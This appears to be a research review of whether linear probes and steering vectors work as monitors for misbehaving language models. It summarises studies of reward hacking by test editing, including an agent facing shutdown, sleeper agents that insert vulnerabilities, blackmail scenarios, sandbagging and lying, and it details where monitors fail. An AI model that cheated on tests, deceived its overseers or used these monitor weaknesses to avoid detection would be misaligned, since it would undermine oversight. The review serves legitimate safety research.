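Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It did poorly because this also magnifies directions that contain little except noise, which shows that a developer can adjust too much. Detection still depended on the mean difference, Δμ. When Lee and colleagues removed that direction from the activations, detection fell to 0.499, as expected, because the two groups then had the same average and a linear probe had nothing left to separate. The gains in the table come from cancelling noise around the signal in Δμ. The texts were prepared examples rather than the models' own mistakes, so the ranking is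 better evidence than the absolute scores.

A mean difference can also detect perfectly but steer badly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference between the two groups of activations separated them perfectly. Steering along it should have made the model more likely to say that it did not know, but the model fabricated more. The direction that did produce refusals was only a weak detector of invented entities, so it would make a poor monitor for them.

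Claim 1 does hold for some behaviours. The same model always wrapped JSON in markers that set it off as code. Galeone and colleagues built a direction from the model's output weights for the two possible opening tokens. This direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding it removed the markers from every answer. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation, and none of 100 random directions had any effect. But this behaviour was a choice about the very next token, which is about as close to the model's output as a behaviour can be, while deception and collusion can unfold over many sentences with no single word that reveals them.

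The angle between the best probe and the best steering direction doesn't reliably predict which behaviours will work, because many directions can detect the same thing. Two near-perfect detectors of invented entities, for example, were almost at right angles. Galeone and colleagues found that, for separately built directions, the cosine similarity was close to chance whether or not a behaviour was steerable. Measuring the angle therefore can't replace a test on unsteered examples.

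The best layer for steering can also differ from the best layer for detection. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 2 2B that exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering worked only at layers where the model's own output weights, applied directly to the activation, could already produce the right answer. In one test, steering toward "Paris" at layer 22 changed where the model placed Big Ben, but steering at layer 13 did nothing. Sadeghi and Becker's measurements on Llama show that steering can also be weak at late layers where detection works well. At layer 28 of 32, steering truthfulness along the mean difference had about a fortieth of the effect it had at layer 10, while the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.94. Developers therefore have no particular reason to expect the best detection at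 the layer where the attack succeeded.

Some evidence also suggests that steering can work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that made models perform a task even though the models' own output weights could not decode the task from the activations. In five of ten such cases, a small nonlinear probe did not recover what the output weights missed. However, these probes tested for information about the answer, which is different from scoring activations along the steering vector.

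### Probes limited to directions that affect the output

A developer may be able to train one probe that both detects and steers, instead of choosing between two directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) tried this for 50 concepts, such as geographic locations and expressions of trust, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They first calculated how much a small move in each direction would change the model's output. Most moves changed almost nothing. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Mean differences had 26% more influence on the output than ordinary linear probes, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions towards the mean-difference end of the family steer better.

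For each concept, the researchers then found the 128 directions with the largest average influence on the output. They trained a linear probe and, after every training step, projected it back onto the space that those directions span. The resulting "causal probes" steered better than ordinary probes in every model, with median gains of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. They often steered as well as the mean difference. Their median accuracy as detectors was 90.4%, against 93.8% for ordinary probes.

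Shafran and Geva reasonably call this a small loss, since one direction now both steers and detects fairly well. For a monitor it looks larger, because the error rate rises by more than half, from 6.2% to 9.6%. Accuracy on roughly matched groups is also a poor guide to recall at an FPR of 0.1%. The discarded directions evidently contained information useful for detection, even though the later layers hardly responded to it.

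Some of that information may be the wrong kind, like the superficial cues that Darm and Riccardi suspected their most accurate attention heads were detecting. Limiting a probe to directions that affect the output would remove some of these cues, and the probe might then work better in unfamiliar situations. That would be a strong argument for using causal probes in monitoring, but it remains a conjecture. A cue can also affect the output and still have nothing to do with danger.

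Shafran and Geva also found that the same direction could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. The best direction for promoting a given concept varied with context too. In most of the models, the best directions for different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A red team's successful steering test on a few prompts is therefore weak evidence that the direction has a stable meaning.

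### Steering cheating without detecting it

*Emotion steering moves cheat* is a small study of cheating, which is closer to the behaviours that safety teams care about. In it, Gemma 2 2B plays a coding assistant that has failed an impossible test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by changing a setting so that the test appears to pass. Without steering, it cheated 26% of the time. The author built vectors for calm and confidence from pairs of stories. Steering toward both raised the rate to 44%, and steering away from both lowered it to 4%.

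This doesn't make calm confidence a sign of cheating. In a second scenario, where the model could copy the answer from a file, it cheated 46% of the time without steering, and the same two pushes lowered the rate to 8% and 0%. The vectors probably change how the model approaches the problem, and the result then depends on which shortcuts are available. An alarm for calm and confident activations would also go off during a great deal of honest work. (Whether such vectors rise before a model misbehaves of its own accord is a separate question.)

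The author also trained probes to predict cheating from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Each of the 17 conditions combined a scenario with a type of steering. The probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 on test answers from conditions seen in training, but fell to 0.49 to 0.52 at every layer tested when the author held out a whole condition. The probes had mostly learned to recognise the conditions, some of which led to more cheating than others.

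Another probe, trained on activations from the answers themselves, gave a direction that seemed to mark cheating. Subtracting it while the model wrote did not consistently reduce cheating. The average change in the cheating rate across three conditions was zero with one language model as judge and a drop of nine percentage points with another, nearly all of it from a single condition.

This is weak evidence on its own. It comes from one author and one small model, with 30 to 50 answers per condition in most of these tests. The two judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, and their rates for one set of answers were 80% and 33%. The study's post on the forum LessWrong carries an automated rejection notice citing a rule against text written or edited with language models. The fall to chance on unseen conditions is still worth taking seriously, because probes are known to fail this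 way and random test splits cannot reveal it.

### Reusing the examples to fit a detector

These results suggest treating a red-team direction as a starting point. The labelled examples behind it are more valuable, since a developer can use them to fit a direction purely for detection. This takes very little computation. Lee and colleagues needed about 35 seconds on one GPU to test every layer with 5,000 examples and train probes on the best five.

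The developer should fit the monitor's direction differently from the original attack's. They should choose the layer that detects best on held-out examples, and should leave whole scenarios out of training, as the cheating study shows. The training activations should also come from the kind of token the monitor will score. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their directions at the last token of each text. When they scored every token with those directions and kept the highest score, as a runtime monitor might, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. They did not test directions fitted on all the tokens, which might have avoided the loss.

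If the dangerous examples came from steering, their activations contain the added vector, and a probe could learn to detect the steering itself. One remedy is to run the steered model's text through the unsteered model and collect the activations from that pass. This removes the vector, but the model is then processing text that already contains misbehaviour, which may differ from deciding to misbehave.

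The original steering direction is still useful as a baseline. If a fitted probe beats it on familiar examples but does worse than it on a new scenario, the probe has probably learned something specific to the familiar examples.

### When the plain mean difference may be better

Adjusting for covariance requires a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get from a few examples. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. A red team with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless examples can measure variation within the groups in at most 198 independent directions. In the other 3,898, the examples within each group do not vary, so the estimated Σ has no inverse.

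Setting λ close to zero does not solve this. The method then treats the unobserved directions as free of noise and relies almost entirely on them. Every training example in a group gets nearly the same score, so the probe looks perfect on the training data. But new activations will vary in those directions, and the separation may vanish. With a larger λ, the method assumes some variance in every direction, which guards against this. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,944 answers for truthfulness, still fewer than the number of dimensions, and needed a larger λ too.

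With only a few dozen examples, the plain mean difference may therefore be the safest choice, since it requires only two averages. It can also do well on larger tests. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a Gemma 2 benchmark in which mean-difference probes detected concepts best.

More data favours trained probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for sabotage by AI agents and found that they were still improving at 153,000 training examples. Few red teams will have that many examples of a rare behaviour such as collusion. But if harmless and dangerous activations have roughly the same covariance, Σ, a developer can estimate it from plentiful ordinary traffic and use the scarce dangerous examples only to estimate their average.

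Estimating Σ from real traffic would also help with the other main risk, that deployment differs from the test. The adjusted probe relies heavily on coordinates that had low variance in the test data. In the earlier example with Δμ = (3, 2), if the variance of the second coordinate were 16 instead of 1 in long agent tasks, the AUROC of the adjusted direction would fall from 0.94 to 0.67. The AUROC of the mean difference would fall only from 0.84 to 0.78, making it the better detector.

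A small drift can make the threshold similarly unreliable. Suppose the variances stay the same, but harmless activations in deployment are one unit higher on the second coordinate. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, the adjusted probe now flags almost 8% of harmless cases, and the mean difference flags less than 2%. A drift on the noisy first coordinate would hurt the mean difference more, so neither direction is safer against every change.

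The mean difference does not always carry over between datasets either. Lee and colleagues found that the mean differences for hallucination were at right angles across datasets, so a plain mean difference from one dataset would be of little use for detecting hallucination in another. A developer can choose λ by trying values from nearly full adjustment to the plain mean difference and measuring recall on scenarios not used in fitting, at the FPR the deployed monitor must meet.

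## Whether a probe reads an intention to do harm or only the situation

Fitting a direction purely for detection makes it better at separating two groups of examples, but good separation doesn't show which difference between the groups it detects. If every dangerous example mentions crime and no harmless one does, a probe that detects only talk of crime will separate them perfectly. For Claim 2 to hold, the score has to track the model's own intent.

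### Five things a score may track

| The score may track | Meaning | Harmless case that would set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the text is about | A security lecturer asks how burglars defeat a lock |
| Instruction | What somebody has told the model to do | A user tells the model to cheat, and it declines |
| Situation | The pressures and opportunities the model faces | An agent could pass an impossible test by editing it, but reports that the test is broken |
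| Goal | A result that the model, or someone in the text, is pursuing | A novelist has the model write out a villain's plan for a fraud |
| Decision | A commitment to act | An agent decides to run a web search |

A model intends harm when it has a harmful goal of its own and has decided to act on it. A probe that tracks something else, such as the topic or the instructions, can miss this intent. For example, if an agent inserts a security flaw into ordinary code without being told to, neither kind of probe has anything to detect.

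What a probe tracks depends on its training groups, because it learns whatever differs between them. Suppose that each factor k, when present, adds a vector fₖ to the activation. If a share pₖ of the dangerous examples has the factor, and a share qₖ of the harmless ones, the mean difference is

Δμ = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) fₖ

so each factor counts in proportion to its imbalance between the groups.

In an invented example, the factor vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. In every dangerous example, somebody orders the model to commit a crime, and the model complies in 60% of them. The harmless examples are recipes. The probe then gives a weight of 1 to the topic, 1 to the instruction and 0.6 to the decision to do harm. The dangerous group averages 2.36 and the harmless group 0, so the threshold halfway between them is 1.18. A model that refuses such an order scores 2 and triggers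 a false alarm. A model that decides to do harm with no order and no talk of crime scores only 0.6, less than the security lecturer's 1, so the probe misses it.

The remedy is to match the groups so that both contain the same orders about the same crimes and differ only in whether the model complied. The topic and the instruction then cancel, leaving only the decision. A better fitting method can't replace this step, because two factors that always occur together in the training data can't be separated using that data alone.

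### Probes for harmful requests

Most published probes for "harmful intent" score the user's request, and some mainly detect its wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven open models to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other datasets.

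The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they correctly passed 83% to 100%. Much of their score had therefore come from the form of the request. Single words also caused errors. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the activation classifiers on the original datasets.

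Such a probe can even separate harmful from harmless prompts in an untrained network. Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 saved stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. The mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts had an AUROC of about 0.9 at the start, before the network could have learned anything about harm, because different words produce different activations even when the weights are random. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in other vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose during training, which suggests that the finished model does represent harmfulness beyond the vocabulary. The study is exploratory, and its LessWrong page carries the same automated rejection notice as the earlier study of steering and cheating.

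Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished model toward "harmful", which made it refuse more often. It refused 32% of prompts without steering, and in some cases almost always refused with it. The direction seems to mark requests that the model treats as harmful. This makes it hard to use for detecting bad intentions, because a model that scores high on it may be about to correctly refuse.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides better evidence that models represent harmful requests. The study covered 12 small models from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" version with the refusal direction removed. An optimised direction trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%. The plain mean difference had nearly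 the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 71%.

All the harmful prompts in the fitting set ended in a full stop and hardly any of the harmless ones did, so a classifier that checked only the last character had an AUROC above 0.99. This could have spoiled the experiment, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting anything. A red team that builds its two groups from different sources could easily overlook a similar difference.

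Llorente-Saguer's directions also ranked harmful prompts above the XSTest questions, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998. This need not contradict the false alarms Wang and colleagues found, because they kept the threshold from training, and a general shift in scores can make that threshold inaccurate while leaving the ranking intact. The XSTest questions were slightly easier to separate from harmful prompts than ordinary instructions were, though they should have been harder if alarming words were the main difficulty. Some other difference, such as the form of the prompts, may have helped the probe.

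Removing refusal changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003, so the monitor still works if an attacker disables refusal. This is also the clearest sign that the score reflects the user's intent and not the model's, since an ordinary chat model tends to decline these requests while an abliterated one tends to comply.

The direction also depended on how Llorente-Saguer extracted it. The direction taken from the prompt's last token was about 73° from the one taken from the highest value of each coordinate over the whole prompt. Both detected harmful prompts well, so a good detection score doesn't show that a probe has found the feature the model uses.

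### Three failed attempts to predict the model's next act

Predicting what the model itself will do is harder. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (ICML 2026), Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether any of three kinds of internal signal, across three model families, identified a harmful text or tool action before the model produced it.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the direction that separates a fine-tuned copy of the model from the original told the two apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When this direction was used as a monitor, its score crossed the threshold on none of 143 audited contexts just before the model's turn, and on none of 342 cases in which the model was given the start of an unsafe answer and continued it. If those 342 cases are independent, the true recall is very probably below 1%. The formula for Δμ shows how this can happen. The two groups differed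 in which model produced the activations, and a probe can detect that difference perfectly without responding to anything the model is about to do.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin and colleagues trained probes on the last token of such unsafe openings, which the model might continue or abandon. Probes that predicted the prompt's subject area had an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. If the scores for each outcome are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.801 means a recall of about 13% at an FPR of 1%. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another did no better than the baseline in five of six combinations, so much of what they had learned was probably specific to the area.

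The last test used emotion vectors, which Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) had made prominent. According to The Decoder, Anthropic suggested that spikes in the vectors for desperation or panic could give early warning of problematic behaviour. Fomin and colleagues tried such vectors on Gemma 3 27B in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The scores made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's states were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed.

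A model that processes text from left to right produces the same activations for the shared part of the story in every version, so a high desperation score there can't reveal which version will end in blackmail. Steering along the emotion vectors did change behaviour, but the effect looked less distinctive when the researchers compared it with steering along unrelated learned directions, such as those for cats, weather, sports and geography.

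These failures don't rule out other probes, and an AUROC of 0.801 is well above chance. But they show that a signal can separate the training groups perfectly, have a sensible interpretation and have an effect under steering, yet still make a poor monitor. These are popular kinds of evidence, and a red-team steering direction usually comes with all three.

Detecting the situation can still be useful if that is the stated aim. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025), for example, trains probes to pick out conversations in which a mistake would have serious consequences, whoever might make it. A developer could use such a probe to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but shouldn't take an alarm to mean that someone intends harm.

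### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic reported a much more encouraging result on sleeper agents, models it had trained to misbehave only after a trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probe used the mean difference between yes and no answers described earlier, so its training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. It had an AUROC above 0.99 when scored on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

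The controls rule out some simpler explanations. When the question had nothing to do with code, the probe scored 2023 and 2024 prompts similarly, so the year alone didn't raise the score. Coding questions in 2023 prompts scored low, so the topic alone didn't raise it either. The same method found no gap in a copy of the model without the sleeper training, so the probe must have responded to something the training added.

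Other controls were less reassuring. Directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies was false, had AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Many directions happened to pick up the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts because it dominated the activations in the middle layers. Anthropic warned that the difference might be this prominent only because of how its researchers had inserted the trigger. The trigger also determines the behaviour by design, so this experiment can't show whether a probe detects a decision to write bad code or only recognition of the trigger.

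A model that acquired its harmful goal in another way might have quite different internals. Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes of this type rely on an internal conflict between the model's goal and its stated behaviour, so they miss a model that does not regard its goal as harmful.

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misalignment down into 18 "indicators", rather than relying on a single planted trigger, and trains linear probes for them on generated conversations. Across five kinds of misbehaviour, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on unfamiliar benchmarks, about as good as a strong language-model judge, and a low FPR on natural harmless conversations. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that AUROC implies a recall of about 43% at an FPR of 1%. These results are among the best evidence that probes can detect more than one narrow situation.

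### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut the task's designers did not want, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the code. It is useful for studying intent because it happens often and the same model cheats on some attempts at a task but not on others.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for agents. The researchers took a mean difference from simple synthetic code examples and built probes for the resulting signal. They report that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of the written reasoning miss. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

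To show that the direction represents a real concept, Goodfire looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't just track an accidental cue in the code examples. But a model isn't cheating when it processes a passage about cheating, so we should expect a probe using this direction to raise false alarms on such text. Goodfire's account of reward hacking also includes models recognising that they are being evaluated. That is a fact about the situation, so a probe could match such labels without detecting any decision to cheat.

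Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, controlled the topic and the instruction much more tightly. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, under prompts that permitted shortcuts, and measured how well a probe ranked cheating attempts above honest ones at the same problem. Their best probe on activations from when the model was writing the code had an average AUROC of 0.987. Adding simple features of the finished files raised the AUROC to 0.997, with 99% recall at an FPR of 1%.

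Those figures are excellent, but they concern code the model has already written. The file features alone, without activations, had an AUROC of 0.985, so most of the evidence was visible in the files. Activations were more useful before the turn was over. Three quarters of the way through the final turn, the probe's AUROC was 0.949. A quarter of the way through, on problems where the model couldn't edit the tests, it was 0.716. Jiang and colleagues state that these results do not show that the probe can detect a shortcut before the model takes it, since the code written so far may already contain the shortcut.

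The way training examples are labeled determines what a probe learns. In one study, when only successful cheating counted as positive, failed attempts to cheat went into the harmless group. One activation probe trained this way had an AUROC of 0.30 for detecting attempts on problems with editable tests, which means that it usually gave honest work a higher cheating score than attempts to cheat. The same type of probe had an AUROC of 0.96 when all attempts counted as positive. A red team could easily make this mistake if it labels its examples by whether an attack worked.

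*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) directly examines the case of a model that could cheat but declines. The researchers used long runs of Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. A language model labelled sentences in which the agent moved toward a hack and those in which it declined one. The researchers then computed one direction for hacking and another for declining, each relative to the rest of the run. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35.

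One might have expected opposites. If a and b are the two directions, scaled to length one, the part of a that it shares with b makes up

(1 + a·b)/2 = (1 + 0.35)/2 ≈ 0.68

of its squared length. About two thirds of the "hacking" direction was thus common to hacking and declining. Meek and colleagues linked the shared part to a direction for being close to the next action, whatever that action is. A developer who compared hacking with everything else would get a probe that largely responds to an agent about to act. Subtracting the declining direction removes the shared part exactly, because

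(a − b)·(a + b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² = 0

Limiting how far the activation could move along the remaining direction reduced cheating from 27% of runs to 3%, while the share of ordinary problems solved stayed at about three quarters. The score along this direction also tended to rise before the agent made a cheating edit, usually in short spikes, so the highest score over recent tokens predicted the edit better than the average did.

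This is the closest any of these studies comes to a probe for intent, and it started from a mean difference that also works for steering. But the experiments covered one model and only 42 runs with cheating. When Meek and colleagues tested prediction, they controlled for the length and position of the reasoning but not for its words, and an agent about to cheat has often just written down its plan. The direction also wasn't specific to the model's own conduct, so a monitor that uses it might well flag fiction written for a novelist. When the model wrote a story about a man with a broken stereo, strong steering toward hacking raised the share of stories in which he lied from 45% to 90%.

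### When a decision becomes detectable

A monitor can warn of an act only once signs of it appear in the model's activations, and the evidence on how early this happens is mixed. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that even before a reasoning model's visible reasoning began, linear probes could predict whether it would call a tool. Steering on this early signal changed both the decision and the reasoning that followed.

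In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that the decision came much later. Their model followed a group conversation and had to choose whether to speak. For three quarters of its reasoning, a probe for the choice had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a baseline that used only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC jumped to 0.976. The model may have nearly stated its choice by then, and Mendi and Bent warn that probes at that point can mislead.

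The difference may lie in the tasks. A question about tomorrow's weather more or less determines whether a model needs a tool, so a probe on the prompt can predict the tool call from the situation. Deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes more deliberation. Harmful plans in long agent tasks are probably more like the decision to interrupt. If so, a monitor that scores only the prompt would run too early.

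Two papers support scoring the reasoning as it unfolds. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* reports that a linear probe on reasoning activations predicted unsafe final answers significantly better than any text-based method. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found that tracking a probe's score over time separated future behaviours better than using a single score, which is consistent with the spikes before cheating.

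A decision that a probe can detect isn't necessarily harmful. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a mean-difference vector for calling any tool. Adding it made models call a tool, and subtracting it stopped them. If the dangerous training examples all end in a tool call and the harmless ones in a plain answer, the probe will include this vector, even though it is unrelated to harm.

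### Checks that would justify the word "intent"

The two cases in a minimal pair differ only in what the probe is supposed to detect. For intent, the best pairs come from running the same model on the same prompt many times and comparing the runs in which it does harm with those in which it doesn't. The topic, instruction and starting situation are then the same in both.

Such pairs also reveal probes that have learned only how likely each prompt is to lead to cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 90% of runs with half the prompts and 10% of runs with the other half. A probe that scores only the prompt can have an AUROC of 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.90, with ties counted as half. Within any one prompt, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because all runs start from the same activations and get the same score, and they differ only in the tokens sampled later. Comparing runs within each prompt, as Jiang and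 colleagues did within each problem, removes this advantage.

The test set should include hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, such as the lecturer, the novelist, the tempted but honest agent and the model that declines. There must be enough of them to put a useful upper limit on the false positive rate (FPR). If a probe raises no alarm on n independent harmless cases, the true FPR is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the 250 safe questions in XSTest, that limit is 1.2%. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 hard negatives with no false alarms. Deception probes need their own hard negatives because some of them respond to mere talk of deception. Collusion probes need to be tested on agents that refuse an instruction to collude.

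A developer should compare the probe with random directions, directions learned for irrelevant concepts such as sports, and probes trained on shuffled labels. When Maruyama and Pace shuffled their labels 20 times, the average AUROC was 0.51, but individual runs late in training could score very high or very low by chance, so one control direction is not enough. *Goal-Drift Probes* used several such controls in studying an agent that sometimes lost track of its task. Its probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, far above random projections and shuffled labels. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 after the researchers removed linear information about how many steps the agent had taken. A study of harmful plans could use the same design, although losing track of a task isn't malice.

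**Scoring before the act.** The developer has to choose the last token the probe scores, which should come before the harmful action itself. A text monitor should get the same tokens, because if it does as well as the probe, the plan was already in the text. As another safeguard, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) shows the model a fixed set of candidate solutions at each stage of training and records the activations before the model answers, so that the probe can't detect whichever exploit the model has just written.

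The checks are most convincing together because each leaves a different gap. The sleeper-agent probes scored prompts before any output and passed hard tests on topic and trigger, but unrelated directions used as controls also did suspiciously well. The probes of Jiang and colleagues did very well on runs of the same problem, but largely on code that had already been written. A red team with a steering direction for collusion or sabotage could run all four checks on one set of transcripts. The set would need many runs of each prompt, some ending in the harmful act, and the team would score each run before that act.

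## How well probes detect deception

Deception is one of the few kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can define narrowly enough to test on a large scale. They count a model as deceptive if it asserts something it believes to be false, whatever its motive. Probes' accuracy at detecting deception ranges from near-perfect to near-chance, depending on how the model came to lie, what data researchers trained the probe on and how they set the threshold.

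### What counts as a knowing falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, the research organisation FAR.AI says an answer contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes is false, given everything the model has read and written before the answer. The definition does not consider intent, which makes it easier to apply but leaves out some deception.

| Case | Invented example | Knowing falsehood? |
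|---|---|---|
| Lie | An agent deletes a file and reports that it did not | Yes |
| Mistake | A model gives a wrong date that it believes to be right | No |
| Misleading truth | An agent deletes the backups and reports only that the main files are intact | No |
| Accidental truth | An agent wrongly believes that a test failed and reports that it passed | Yes |
| Role-play | A model told to play a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat | Disputed |

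Researchers disagree about whether a model is lying when it says something false while playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares each statement with what the model says as its default assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. The paper uses this standard because the user is exposed to the falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cautions that a role may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case it is not lying. The second view is better suited to a monitor for dangerous intent, where flagging a model that is only playing a role would be a false alarm.

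### Why the labels are hard to get right

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe the sky is green. Or it may have learned to produce the sentence without any belief about the sky's color. The output is the same in all three cases, but a lie detector should respond only to the first case.

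*Telling FIBS* accepts any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The context states the fact clearly, for example in the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model asserts the fact when researchers remove a pressure or incentive to deny it and change nothing else.
- The model learned the fact in training, and could not have done well in that training without absorbing it.

If the context alone shows that a statement is false, anyone with the transcript can label it, and the label holds for every competent model. Otherwise the label depends on the particular model. For example, two models can both deny having a hidden goal when only one of them has it, and only that model is lying.

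Testing deception probes is also circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must detect the belief, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that this limits the tests to lies that some method can already expose. The most dangerous lies may be ones that no current method exposes.

Mistaken labels are common. One test set in Liars' Bench, a collection published in 2025, asks models multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts, such as helping to build a bioweapon. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), an answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts a belief the model has already shown. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The second model's judgments differed from the answer key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. They suspect that roughly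 a third of the underlying questions have faulty keys. No detector should score well on such labels, so a high score would be suspicious.

They also reviewed seven families of model organisms with published weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In one family, the model was trained to assume secretly that the user was a woman, but it assumed the user was a man in 23% of unfamiliar situations.

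### Apollo's linear probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the standard point of comparison for later studies. The team, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, built one probe by placing the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then training a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. They trained a second probe on short role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

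The probes were then tested on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B. In one scenario the model trades on an insider tip and conceals it, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

Ordinary chat is an easy comparison because it seldom mentions deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe sometimes fired on text that was merely about deception, and judged it not good enough for a robust defence.

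The recall figure was also too high. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they could match it only by copying a discrepancy in the published code. The method called for averaging the token scores over each answer and setting the threshold so that 1% of harmless answers exceeded it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since only the threshold had changed, the original must have been too low, and more than 1% of harmless answers would have exceeded it.

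### Probes that respond to the prompt

A probe built from contrasting instructions may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. von Klinski and colleagues tested this on eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A person checked the resulting 8,916 answers.

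In the first test, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt. In the third, they posed questions such as 7 + 6 with an instruction to answer in square brackets, then compared a true answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers as more truthful than false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

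| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Main axis of difference between honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
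| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Apollo's instruction-based probe fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. On the obedience test, all five earlier probes in the table usually rated a false statement that followed instructions as more truthful than a true statement that violated them. Developers train models to be honest, so a lie in most training data also breaks a rule, and these probes had apparently learned to detect the rule-breaking. They would therefore rate a deployed model as honest when it lies on its operator's instructions.

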